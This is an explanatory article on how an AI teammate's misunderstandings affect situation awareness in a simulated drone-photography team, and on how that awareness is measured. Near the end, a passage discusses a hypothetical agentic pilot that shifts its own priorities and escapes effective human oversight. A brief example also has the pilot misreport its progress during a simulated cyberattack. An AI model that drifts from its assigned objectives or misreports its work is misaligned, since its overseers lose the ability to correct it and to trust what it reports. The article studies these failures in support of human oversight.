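# When an AI teammate misunderstands: how agent failures affect a team's situation awareness and its ability to correct the agent

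## Situation awareness, agent failures and the simulated drone task

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one autonomous agent, a computer program with its own job in the team. The agent and its teammates depend on each other's work. An agent can misunderstand what a teammate tells it, or act without allowing for what a teammate still needs. The people on the team then have to notice the mistake and correct the agent, usually while doing their own work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, treat this as a problem of situation awareness, which is roughly a person's understanding of what is happening around them. Much of the experimental evidence comes from Arizona State University, where two people and an AI pilot fly a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground.

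In one failure from those experiments, the drone reaches a target, but the pilot sets off for the next one before the photographer has taken a picture. Normally the photographer adjusts the camera and reports a good picture, and the pilot then moves on. The equipment is all still working, but someone has to notice that the aircraft is leaving, realise that the photo is missing, and type an order to turn round. The reference sheet at the photographer's workstation gave the wording for that order, "Go back to H-area." *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019), a master's thesis on one of the experiments, reports that teams first met this failure at the second target of their third mission, and met it again in their fifth, seventh and ninth missions.

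### Situation awareness in a person and in a team

The usual definition of situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley proposed in 1988, has three levels. Perception means noticing the relevant facts, comprehension means understanding what they mean together, and projection means foreseeing what will happen next. In the episode above, a photographer with good situation awareness sees that the distance to the target is growing, understands that the pilot has left too early, and expects the drone to be out of range soon. Awareness can fail at each level. A photographer busy with the shutter speed may never look at the distance, and another may look but assume that the pilot is circling back.

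The concept of situation awareness is useful partly because it predicts how well people perform. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which it did, in fields including military aviation.

Members of a team need to know different things. Endsley (1995) therefore defined team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. The pilot has to obey the altitude limit at the next target, so it isn't enough for the navigator to know it. The team is no worse off, however, if the photographer doesn't know the route three waypoints ahead.

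Shared situation awareness is a narrower concept, which Endsley and Jones defined in 2001 as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of the things they both need to know. For example, the pilot and the photographer both need to know which target they are working on and how high the drone should fly over it. If the pilot is applying the settings for a different target, they no longer share this awareness, even if both feel confident.

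These definitions start from what individual members know. Gorman and colleagues instead define team awareness as "coordinated perceptions and coordinated actions", a definition Saner (2009) sets beside Endsley's. The drone researchers mostly measure team awareness in terms of this coordination.

The National Academies committee also applies these terms to software. It says an AI teammate may need a working model of the task, its human teammates and its own limits, which does not imply that it is conscious. The committee expects mismatches between people and AI systems to be common, because they take in information through different channels and interpret it with different models.

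### Automation, autonomy and how each can fail

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation does a narrow, well-defined job under conditions its designer or operator has fixed in advance. An autonomous system can make decisions independently of human control, has some authority to direct its own actions, and can adapt to situations it was not designed for. They give the example of a pilot who trusts an autopilot with his or her life without much thought, but would probably recoil from a dangerous mission in which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted human wingman. The autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, whereas the drone has to decide for itself when to help, and the pilot has to trust that it will.

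The line between automation and autonomy is not sharp. Lyons and colleagues concede that it depends partly on the observer, since both kinds of machine run on algorithms. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, treat automation as the low end of a spectrum and autonomy as the high end.

The AI pilot in the drone experiments would not score well on learning or adaptation. It can handle routine coordination but little else. Lematta notes that it does not confirm understanding a message, respond to subtle signs of how a teammate is getting on, or anticipate. It qualifies as an autonomous teammate mainly because of its position in the team. It controls the aircraft and requests the information it lacks, and no one else can do its job.

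The distinction matters because automation and autonomy fail differently. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, describe automation failures as faults that cut off access to information or to some function of the aircraft. In one, the photographer's display stops showing the flight data, and a teammate has to read the numbers from another workstation and type them into the chat. An autonomy failure is a fault in the agent's own decisions, in how it interprets or applies a message. The equipment works, but the pilot might receive the correct altitude and fly at a different one.

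A blank display is fairly obvious, at least to the person sitting in front of it, but an autonomy failure has to be inferred from the agent's behaviour. The AI pilot makes this harder because it never confirms that it has understood a message, so its silence doesn't show whether it has. Johnson and colleagues add that people may miss an autonomy failure if they trust the agent too much.

Two sorts of autonomy failure recur throughout the drone research:

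- In a **comprehension failure**, the agent does not understand a message or applies it wrongly. The failure is full if the agent goes on asking for information that a teammate has already sent, and partial if it acts on a wrong reading, for instance by setting the wrong airspeed and altitude for the current target.
- In an **anticipation failure**, the agent acts without allowing for what a teammate still needs. Flying on before the photographer has the picture is the standard case.

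The names correspond loosely to Endsley's second and third levels, except that the agent falls short rather than a person. The partial comprehension failure is arguably more awkward for the team than the full one, because people notice a wrong altitude only if they compare what the aircraft is doing with what the team asked for, whereas a repeated question is visible to its recipient in the chat log.

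The participants' reference sheets, which Lematta reproduces, explain how the pilot could misread messages in ordinary use. For example, the navigator might announce the next waypoint, an exit point called SEL. Before the navigator gives SEL's restrictions, the photographer might ask the pilot to climb above 3,000 feet, meaning for the current target. The pilot may apply that altitude to SEL. If the navigator then writes that there are no restrictions, the pilot has contradictory instructions about SEL and none about the target. The sheets therefore told participants to put everything about a waypoint into a single message, in plain sentences. Clear messages could not prevent the failures that the experimenters injected, which occurred on a schedule.

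The papers differ slightly in what they count as an autonomy failure. Some of the experiments end with a simulated cyberattack in which the pilot heads for enemy territory. Johnson and colleagues count this attack as an autonomy failure, as do Bhatti and colleagues, but Lematta lists it separately, so totals for "autonomy failures" may not cover the same events in different papers.

### The drone task

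The simulation reproduces the ground station of a remotely piloted aircraft. Each of the three workstations gives its operator only part of what the team needs.

| Role | Job | Can see | Needs from teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Plans and updates the route | Map, waypoint restrictions, aircraft status | News of whether the photo succeeded |
| Pilot (the AI) | Flies the aircraft | Flight controls, current route, airspeed and altitude | The next waypoint and its restrictions, the camera's requirements, word that the photo is done |
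| Photographer | Takes and judges the photos | Camera controls, aircraft status, examples of good photos | The radius within which a photo of the target counts, and a suitable altitude and airspeed |

Teammates communicate only by text chat, which suits the researchers because the chat log contains every message between them. The navigator and photographer sit in the same room, separated by a partition, and the pilot's workstation is elsewhere.

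Each photograph requires a fixed sequence, which the researchers call information, negotiation and feedback. In the sample messages on the reference sheets, the navigator first tells the pilot that the next waypoint, H-area, is a target with an airspeed limit of 50 to 200 knots, no altitude restriction and an effective radius of 5 miles. The pilot and the photographer then negotiate. The photographer might need the drone above 3,000 feet for the camera settings to work, and they must find an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera and stay within the navigator's limits. Once in range, the photographer takes the picture, compares it with the examples and gives the team feedback, such as "Got the photo. Let's go." If the picture is poor, they try again.

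The injected failures break this sequence at different steps. When the pilot keeps asking for waypoint details, the team cannot move past the information step. When the pilot applies the wrong altitude, the negotiation produces nothing the photographer can use. When it flies on early, it skips the feedback step.

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises the first three experiments in the series. Missions lasted 40 minutes. Most had 11 to 13 targets inside restricted zones, which the drone had to enter and leave at set points, and the hardest had 20. The first two experiments had five missions each. The third, in which the researchers injected failures, had ten, spread over two sessions a week or two apart. With twelve targets in 40 minutes, a team had a little over three minutes for each, including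 travel. In the later training experiment, Johnson and colleagues gave teams seven minutes to deal with most failures, so a slow recovery could use up the time for two targets.

The participants were mostly students, paid $10 an hour, who learned the task that day from a slideshow and a practice mission. They had none of a professional crew's background and only a few hours to judge what the agent could and could not do.

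### Why a person plays the AI

In the experiments with injected failures, a trained experimenter in another room plays the AI pilot from a script. The researchers tell the navigator and photographer that this teammate is a synthetic agent, a setup known as the Wizard of Oz method. The script governs what the pilot writes, when it writes and how it flies. It imitates a real synthetic pilot that an earlier project built on ACT-R, a software model of human cognition. That program flew the drone itself in the second experiment.

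Johnson and colleagues give two reasons for using a script instead of a real agent. First, building and reconfiguring a real agent takes a good deal of time and money, whereas writing a new script takes little of either. Second, a real agent's errors would be inconsistent. It might misread one team's messages five times and another's not at all, and the researchers could not then tell whether the second team was better at recovering or had merely been luckier. With a script, as Bhatti and colleagues point out, researchers can reliably introduce the same autonomy failures for every team.

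The method depends on participants believing the story, and there is some evidence that this belief affects how they behave. In the first experiment, the "synthetic" pilot was another participant, who had a normal command of English and no script. Demir, McNeese and Cooke report that teams who thought this pilot was a machine still planned less, and offered it more suggestions, than teams who knew it was human.

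Because the experimenters decide how often the agent fails, the results can show how people respond to failures but not how often a real agent would fail. The scripted pilot is also limited by design. In Bhatti and colleagues' version, it ignored misspelled and unclear messages, which a modern language model would usually understand. The details of how people made this agent understand them may therefore become outdated sooner than the broader finding that they had to notice a misunderstanding before they could correct it.

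### Working beside an agent and supervising one

Johnson and colleagues describe the AI pilot in the drone experiments as filling a "peer-like role". They contrast this with supervisory control, in which a person oversees a machine that does the work. Many practical uses of autonomous systems are supervisory, such as when an operator watches several aircraft and steps in when one gets into difficulty.

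The photographer is more likely than a supervisor to notice a failure, because the photographer cannot take a picture unless the pilot flies correctly. A supervisor may have no task that the agent's failure interrupts, and so has to find the error by monitoring. The National Academies committee warns that a person's situation awareness is much more likely to be low when an AI system takes over every aspect of a function for any length of time. The committee does not expect people to catch errors before they happen if a system runs too fast or handles too much data for anyone to follow, though people may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves afterwards.

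A supervisor can often take over an agent's controls, but the navigator and photographer can only direct the agent pilot back to the target by text, which is why persistence in messaging matters so much in these experiments. A supervisor may also have monitoring as a main duty, while the photographer has a camera to operate.

*A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025) proposes that how much awareness a person needs depends on the conditions, people's roles and how capable the robot is. In an easy environment or with a capable robot, even very low operator awareness need not hurt the team. In a hard environment, or with a robot that can do little for itself, the team needs a well-informed human. This hypothesis is about human-robot teams in general, but it fits the drone task reasonably well. A photographer can get through a routine target knowing very little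 about what the pilot is doing, but that lack of awareness hurts the team at the target where the pilot leaves early.

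## Theories of how an agent's misunderstanding spreads through a team

Suppose the drone is flying to H-area. The navigator has announced the target, which has no altitude restriction, and the photographer has asked the pilot for more than 3,000 feet. The pilot receives the request but flies at 2,000 feet, which is a partial comprehension failure. The photographer expects a usable view of the target and doesn't get one. The navigator sees the aircraft on its planned route and starts typing the details of the next waypoint.

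One wrong setting has already made the photographer lose a picture and put the navigator's plan out of date. Human factors researchers have three main accounts of what has failed in a case like this. Endsley's account concerns what each member knows, interactive team cognition concerns how the members coordinate, and distributed situation awareness concerns the information distributed across people and equipment.

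### What each member knows

Endsley's definition of team situation awareness depends on what each role requires, so this analysis takes each role in turn. The pilot needs to know the altitude that the photographer asked for. It perceived the message but misunderstood it, and whatever it plans next will build on that mistake. The photographer knows the right altitude but may not have checked the actual one, and so expects a good picture in a few seconds. The navigator has everything the job strictly requires until the photo is late. Then the navigator's forecast of when the team will move on is wrong, and the navigator may send the next waypoint too early.

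The pilot may not count as a member of the team. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) classes Endsley's team theory as one about human teams, in which an intelligent machine is a device that helps people build their awareness. On that reading, the team loses awareness only when the photographer fails to see that the altitude is wrong. The National Academies committee, by contrast, wants an AI teammate's model of the situation to align with those of its human teammates. If we accept that, the team's awareness fails as soon as the pilot misreads the message.

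Stanton, Salmon and Walker's *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* describes a related model that Eduardo Salas and colleagues proposed in 1995. In this model, team members form an understanding, share it, and revise it based on what others tell them. This exchange normally fills gaps in what people know, but it can presumably also pass one member's mistake to another. If the photographer takes the pilot's silence for agreement and tells the navigator that the altitude is settled, the navigator has a false belief that two teammates appear to support.

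Endsley's account implies that the remedy is to get the missing fact to the person who needs it. The National Academies committee recommends displays that show both what a teammate is looking at and how the teammate interprets it. For the drone team, a panel might show the altitude the pilot has taken as the requirement for H-area, so that the photographer could compare it with the altitude in the chat.

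### What the team does together

In *Interactive team cognition*, Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013) object to explaining teamwork by how similar the members' knowledge is. They argue that team cognition is an activity rather than a property or product of the team, that researchers should measure and study it at the level of the whole team, and that it is inseparable from its context. *Team Cognition as Interaction*, another statement of the theory, locates team cognition in the interactions between members.

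From this point of view, the wrong altitude is a break in coordination. The pilot and the photographer went through the negotiation step, but the flight that followed didn't match it. Gorman, Cooke and Winner, in *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments* (2006), ask what it means for a team to be aware of a critical change. For the drone team, it could reasonably mean that the photographer sees the low altitude and tells the pilot, the navigator holds back the next waypoint, and the pilot climbs. Each sees or does a different part, and nobody needs the full explanation. Even a perfectly worded correction is of little use if it reaches the pilot after the drone has left H-area. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, summarise Gorman's view of team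 awareness as getting information to the right member at the right place and time.

The failure can then spread to the navigator as a delay, without anyone passing on a false belief. The team can't take the picture until the altitude is right, and the navigator gets no feedback until the picture is taken. Without that feedback, the navigator doesn't know when to release the next waypoint.

The two accounts differ if the photographer notices the wrong altitude and says nothing. For Endsley, the photographer has good situation awareness, but for Cooke and colleagues the team is unaware because no coordinated response has occurred. The weakness of their approach is that it doesn't explain why the photographer said nothing. The photographer may have been busy, or may have trusted the pilot to correct it, and the chat log would look the same in either case.

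### What the whole system holds

*Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) begins with the example of a fire. A firefighter carries a handheld analyser that measures toxic gas and compares the level with a threshold. The firefighter reads the meter and decides to get out. The incident commander, who has never seen the reading, sees the firefighter pause in a doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The knowledge that leads to the evacuation is spread over two people and an instrument, though the paper attributes awareness to the instrument only in the sense that it holds relevant information.

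Stanton and colleagues argue that members of such a system need compatible views, not identical ones, because they have different jobs, and that aiming for shared awareness could direct attention to the wrong parts of the task. Endsley's notion of shared awareness covers only the facts that both members need, so the two positions are closer on this point than they seem. They differ more over what happens when one member passes information to another. Stanton, Salmon and Walker call each exchange a transaction, in which the recipient fits the information to his or her own purposes. Two airline pilots who hear the same instruction from air traffic control end up with different awareness, because one is flying and the other is monitoring.

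In the H-area case, the right altitude is in the chat log and the wrong one is on the aircraft status displays. The system therefore already contains the evidence of the error, but nobody has compared the two. The target has no altitude restriction, so either altitude fits the navigator's view and the navigator has no reason to object. Only the photographer's view conflicts with what the aircraft is doing.

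Stanton and colleagues make two further claims that bear on correction. First, agents can communicate without words, as the firefighter did by pausing. The photographer can similarly infer from the drone's altitude how the pilot has read the request. Second, one agent can compensate for another's poor awareness. If the photographer can get a usable picture from 2,000 feet by changing the camera settings, the system has coped. On Endsley's account, however, the pilot still misunderstands and may do so again at the next target.

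Stanton, Salmon and Walker apply the theory to the loss of Air France flight 447. The cockpit systems lacked the current airspeed and the autopilot disconnected, and the crew then did not know why it had disconnected or what control inputs would help. The case shows missing information in one part of a system leading to different missing information in another, although the trouble began with equipment rather than an agent's misreading.

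The theory is broad, but Stanton and colleagues deliberately leave out individual differences, so it cannot explain why one photographer catches the error and another misses it. Stanton, Salmon and Walker conclude that no single theory is best. They recommend individual accounts for stable tasks with an accepted right answer, and systems accounts where awareness depends on many interacting parts. The drone task partly fits both descriptions. Each photo has a right altitude, which makes it easy to say who needed to know what, but the recovery depends on several people and a program acting in order.

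### Six steps to a correction

None of these theories includes a procedure for correcting an agent, but correction can be divided into six steps, and a team can fail at any of them.

1. Hold an expectation. The photographer has to know roughly what the pilot should be doing now. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, argue that joint activity depends on the participants being able to predict one another. Someone who has no idea what altitude to expect can't be surprised by 2,000 feet.
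2. Notice the deviation. Expectations guide where people look, and a surprise prompts them to search for an explanation. However, people can perform well-learned tasks with very little checking, as Stanton, Salmon and Walker point out, using driving as their example. A pilot that has flown correctly at ten targets may get only a glance at the eleventh.
3. Attribute it to the agent. A bad picture could also come from the wrong shutter speed, a faulty display or a mistaken request. A photographer who blames the camera will go on adjusting it while the aircraft stays too low.
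4. Choose a message. It has to go to the right teammate and say what should change. Repeating the original request may repeat whatever caused the misreading.
5. Persist. Without a confirmation from the pilot, the sender cannot tell a failed message from a slow response, and giving up after one attempt may leave the error in place.
6. Check that it worked. The altitude has to reach the requested value and stay there long enough for the photo. If the photographer goes back to the camera as soon as the message is sent, nobody may be watching.

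Endsley's theory is most useful for the steps up to attribution, which happen in one person's head, while interactive team cognition is more useful for the messages and the response. This matters in practice because training people to watch the altitude will not help a team whose photographer sees the problem but assumes the navigator is dealing with it.

The kinds of autonomy failure differ in how much of this work they leave to the team.

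| Failure | What the team can see | Tempting wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Full comprehension failure | The pilot repeats a question that a teammate has answered | The teammate forgot to send the answer or misspelled it |
| Partial comprehension failure | The displayed altitude or airspeed differs from the one in the chat | The camera settings are wrong, or the aircraft is still climbing |
| Anticipation failure | The distance to the target grows, with no message from the pilot | The pilot is circling back, or the photo is already done |

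When an agent completely fails to understand a message, its teammates can see the failure in the chat, but it may still be unclear who is at fault. If the pilot ignores misspelled messages, for example, the fault could lie with the pilot or with the sender.

An anticipation failure may produce no message. The navigator can even mistake it for success, because the drone leaves for the next waypoint just as it does after a good photo. Only the photographer knows that the picture is missing. The team also has less time, because every step up to the message has to happen before the drone is out of range. Otherwise, the team must bring it back.

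### Whether "lost awareness" explains anything

These theories assume that situation awareness is real and can be better or worse, which some human factors researchers doubt. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that the field relies on common-sense concepts that lack scientific substance. They say that these concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. Their main example is complacency about automation, but the criticism also applies to situation awareness. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, describe a circular argument in which people explain an error by a lack of situation awareness and cite the error as evidence of that lack.

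An explanation of the drone team's failure could easily become circular. We could say that the photographer failed to correct the pilot because of poor awareness, and then cite that failure as our evidence that the awareness was poor.

Dekker (2015) argues in *The danger of losing situation awareness* that "loss of situation awareness" is a judgement people make in hindsight, when they know more than the person did at the time. This judgement can do harm. In one criminal case he describes, the prosecution argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and had therefore been negligent in causing an accident that killed two people.

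Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) reply to the earlier criticism by pointing to a large body of experiments. Researchers can measure situation awareness through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, supplemented by computer models. They also hold that situation awareness is distinct from performance and that claims about it can be shown to be false. Stanton, Salmon and Walker likewise note that people sometimes perform well with poor awareness and badly with good awareness, so the two cannot be the same thing.

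The reply succeeds where researchers measure awareness separately from the outcome. If they ask the photographer for the drone's altitude before anyone knows how the photo will turn out, the answer might or might not predict a recovery, so the claim could be shown to be wrong. The reply is weaker where they measure team awareness by whether the team overcame the failure, because a score that records the outcome cannot also explain it. Dekker and Hollnagel might prefer such a score, since they propose that the field pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance. Interactive team cognition goes some way in that direction.

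Supporters of situation awareness also answer the complaint about blame. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, Endsley denies that the concept implies blaming the operator and considers it useful for finding out how to improve a design. In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton reply to Dekker that systems, rather than individuals, lose situation awareness, and that he has tacitly adopted only one approach to the concept. Their argument moves the blame away from the photographer, but the reasoning is still circular if someone infers that a system lost awareness from the fact that it failed.

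### Frameworks for more capable agents

Gao and colleagues try to combine the individual and system accounts in a framework for human-AI teams. They criticize most earlier work for considering only the human's awareness or only the AI's. In their framework, the person and the AI each go through a cycle in which a mental model guides action, the action samples or changes the world, and the result updates the model. The team has a similar cycle, made up of "teaming understanding" (what the members jointly believe about the team, the task and how they communicate), "teaming control" (who does what, and who has authority over it) and the world they share. A "transactive part", adapted from distributed situation awareness, connects each member's cycle to the team's.

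On this account, the wrong altitude comes from a fault in the transactive part. The photographer has told the team "above 3,000 feet," but the pilot's own model contains 2,000, and the pilot acts on that figure without first telling anyone. An obvious fix would be for the pilot to repeat the altitude back before applying it.

The framework is conceptual, and Gao and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. They also claim that team performance will not suffer, however badly the process deteriorates, as long as teaming understanding and teaming control hold up. This claim would be hard to test, because it is again open to the circularity objection unless someone can measure understanding and control independently of performance.

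Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, think the larger problem lies with agents that change over time. Theories of team awareness generally assume that repeated interaction brings people's understanding closer together, as members spot discrepancies and correct them. Lou and colleagues question this for agentic AI, systems that plan and act over long periods and can revise their plans, and even their objectives, along the way. A developer may also change an agent by updating its model, altering its instructions or giving it new tools, sometimes without the user knowing.

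In a hypothetical example, an AI pilot gradually gives more weight to saving fuel and less to photo quality. Its information about the current target, altitude and position still matches its teammates', so by the usual definition they have shared awareness. But its teammates do not know that its priorities have shifted until it skips a target. Lou and colleagues use the term "oversight decoupling" for cases like this, where people share the agent's picture of the task but no longer effectively oversee how it makes decisions. They argue that the team also needs "projection congruence", which means people and the agent predict similar futures and weigh competing objectives similarly.

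A further problem, "corrective obsolescence", directly affects the six steps. A correction that worked at one stage may become invalid when the agent's priorities change. The photographer might teach this pilot to stay above 3,000 feet, then find five targets later that it has begun flying lower to save fuel. Checking once that the correction worked would not be enough, and past experience would have made the photographer more confident in an expectation that was now out of date.

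Lou and colleagues also offer a conceptual argument without an experiment, and they consider only one person and one agent. The drone experiments cannot test this argument either, because the scripted pilot makes mistakes but never changes its aims. As a safeguard, Lou and colleagues suggest requiring a person's approval before an agent extends its plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to other systems. These checkpoints might catch a pilot that decides to drop a target from the route, but the photographer would still have to notice if the pilot flew to the right target at the wrong altitude.

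## Probes, ratings and outcome scores: what each measure can detect

A researcher who wants to know whether the photographer noticed the pilot leaving early can stop the simulation and ask, ask while the photographer is working, ask after the mission, or infer the answer from what the team does. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 measurement tools. Five procedures matter most here. The operator answers questions in SAGAT, SPAM and SART, while CAST and the drone studies' "overcome" score record how a team deals with a problem the experimenters created.

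### Questioning the operator

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, hides the displays and asks questions at three levels of awareness (perception, comprehension and projection). In the drone task, the photographer might have to state the current altitude, whether the team has a good photo of the target, and whether the drone will still be in range in 30 seconds. The researchers mark each answer against those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation, and report how many were right at each level.

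Under the recommended protocol, as Moens and colleagues summarise it, the first freeze should come no earlier than three minutes into a trial, and later freezes should come at random, three to six minutes apart. Each should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. This schedule fits the drone task badly because a team has a little over three minutes for each target, so an anticipation failure can begin and end between two freezes. A researcher could freeze the task every time the pilot leaves early, but participants might then learn that a freeze means something has gone wrong.

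The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The experimenter asks one question at a time, and the operator can put off answering until a convenient moment. The operator may look up the answer, so researchers record how long it takes as well as whether it is right. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should respond faster.

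An experimenter can also have a confederate ask these questions as part of the scenario. In the drone task, the confederate could easily do this through the chat, but the questions could distort the measurement. A message asking the navigator whether the team has photographed H-area may alert the navigator to something they had missed.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate three things after the task is over: the demands of the situation (D), the attention they had available (S, for supply) and how well they understood the situation (U). The usual score is U − (D − S), so it falls when the demands exceed the attention available. SART takes little effort to use because it requires no pauses in the task and no task-specific questions. But nobody checks the ratings against what was actually happening, and ratings made only at the end cannot show when an operator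 lost track.

### Recording what the team does

Gorman, Cooke and Winner designed Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST) around the view that awareness lies in how a team coordinates. Experimenters introduce an obstacle, or "roadblock", and observers record who perceives it, who tells whom and who acts. For example, if the pilot leaves H-area early, the photographer should see the distance growing, tell the pilot to go back and tell the navigator to wait, and the pilot should turn round.

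The drone studies also use roadblocks, but their scores retain much less information. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* defines team situation awareness as the degree to which team members took action and overcame roadblocks. In practice, a team scores 1 if it overcomes the roadblock and 0 if it doesn't. In the experiment with injected failures, the team had to overcome the roadblock within a set time to score 1.

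The same researchers also calculate target processing efficiency, which starts at 1,000 and loses one point for every second spent inside the target's radius and 200 points for a bad or missing photo. A team that leaves after 40 seconds without a photo would score 1,000 − 40 − 200 = 760. A team that brings the drone back, spends 260 seconds inside the radius in total and gets a good photo would score 740. The second team has the lower efficiency score even though it corrected the pilot and gets a 1 for team situation awareness, while the first team gets a 0. If a recovery takes more than 200 extra seconds inside the radius, a team would score higher on this measure by giving up.

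### Estimates from the eyes, brain and heart

Physiological sensors appeal to researchers because they can run continuously without interrupting work. Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, conclude that eye tracking has the most reliable links to awareness. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain, is promising, but few studies have tested it. Heart rate and skin conductance respond to workload and stress, so a change in either may be weak evidence of a change in awareness.

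The evidence for eye tracking is mixed. In a review covered by Moens and colleagues, ten studies compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant, and only four found a significant correlation with any eye-tracking measure. An eye tracker can show that the photographer looked at the distance reading, but the photographer may still have assumed that the pilot was circling back.

Shen (2026), in *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, used data from 31 people working on a multitasking simulation with periodic freezes. Simple statistical models combined the sensor readings to predict whether a person's awareness was high or low. The models beat several baselines at predicting perception and comprehension, with EEG contributing most and eye tracking next. For projection, they did not significantly outperform a rule that always gave the same answer.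 When the drone is about to fly out of range, the photographer needs projection more than perception or comprehension.

These models also learn from freeze-probe scores, so they inherit any faults in those scores. Sekkati and colleagues advise treating physiological estimates as signals that can support a decision, not as the truth about what an operator knows.

### How well the scores hold up

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) is the largest comparison of probes, covering 243 studies. One of its tests was sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a measure detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had reason to expect, such as between two display designs. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 73% for real-time probes and 64% for SPAM.

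SAGAT's sensitivity figure depends on how researchers used it. According to Moens and colleagues, the 94% comes from 64 studies that followed the intended method, with real freezes, adequate samples and separate analysis of each level or question. Across all 152 studies, sensitivity was 85.5%. Some of the studies outside that group of 64 asked questions only at the end of a trial or merged all the answers into one score.

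Stopping the task to ask questions, as SAGAT does, seems to do little harm. Moens and colleagues report that none of 11 studies found that SAGAT worsened performance or workload, while 6 of 15 studies found this for SPAM. Some participants still find the freezes disruptive, and there is little evidence on whether the questions change what people notice afterwards. With SPAM, operators can also postpone a question until they are less busy, so it may miss the moments when their awareness is worst.

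SART is a poor measure of what people know. Most studies in the reviews found no significant correlation between SART and the probes. Moens and colleagues conclude that self-ratings mainly reflect people's confidence in their awareness. People may rate their awareness too high after doing well and too low after doing badly. Some studies found that SART scores rose with reported workload, although the formula subtracts demand. Confidence is still worth measuring, since an overconfident photographer may stop checking the pilot.

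Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the current best practice, with some reservations. All the evidence they found for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it, though those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. The evidence on its reliability is limited. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually look for at least 0.70.

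#### Does awareness predict performance?

Endsley's review, first published online in 2019, also reported that awareness scores predict performance well. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object to the review's method. It gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of the paper's correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, however many others were not. It then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. Endsley justified this on the grounds that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. Bakdash and colleagues reply that this reasoning is circular, because the review used the results themselves to judge relevance.

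The scoring rule makes high marks easy to get. Bakdash and colleagues assume a true correlation of 0.29 and a sample of 24 participants, the median in the papers they examined. Under these assumptions, a single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. With three tests, the median number per paper, the chance that at least one reaches significance is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%.

The filtering had discarded 124 of the 241 correlations in 38 of the papers. When all 241 were included, the mean correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29, so awareness accounts for about 8% of the variation in performance rather than 21%. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned or implied further non-significant results without giving the numbers.

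This criticism also weakens the National Academies committee's use of 47 studies from the same review as evidence, since one correlation out of ten could be enough for a study to qualify. Bakdash and colleagues did not recalculate the sensitivity figures, but they point out that those figures rest on a similar rule, so the 94% for SAGAT may also be too high.

Bakdash and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in a full meta-analysis. Across 678 correlations from 77 papers, using ten measures of awareness, the mean correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26. The plausible range for an individual result was −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings better awareness may go with slightly worse performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also describes the association as moderate.

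A modest correlation is not very surprising in a task like the drone simulation, because the photographer may know exactly what is wrong and still fail to get the pilot to turn round. But researchers cannot use either measure in place of the other. Training that raises photographers' SAGAT scores might not produce many more photos, and a missing photo is weak evidence that the photographer had lost track of the situation.

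### One missed photo, measured five ways

Suppose the drone reaches H-area and the pilot leaves after 40 seconds, before the photographer has taken the picture. The pilot then reports in the chat that H-area is done. In the experiments the pilot usually leaves without comment, but in the simulated cyberattack it misreports where it is flying. The photographer knows the photo is missing, but the navigator believes the pilot and starts typing the next waypoint.

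If a SAGAT freeze occurs at this moment, the researchers ask both people the same five questions: the altitude, the current target, whether the team has the photo, what the team should do next, and where the drone will be in a minute. The photographer gets all five right. The navigator gets three right but is wrong about the photo and about what to do next, so their average is 80%. A team in which both people missed only the altitude question would also average 80%, but it would not be in trouble. Averaging the scores hides the useful result, which is the navigator's wrong answer about the photo.

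Comparing the two sets of answers to measure shared awareness reveals the disagreement. But if the photographer had also believed the pilot, both would have given the same wrong answers, so researchers also need to check the answers against the facts.

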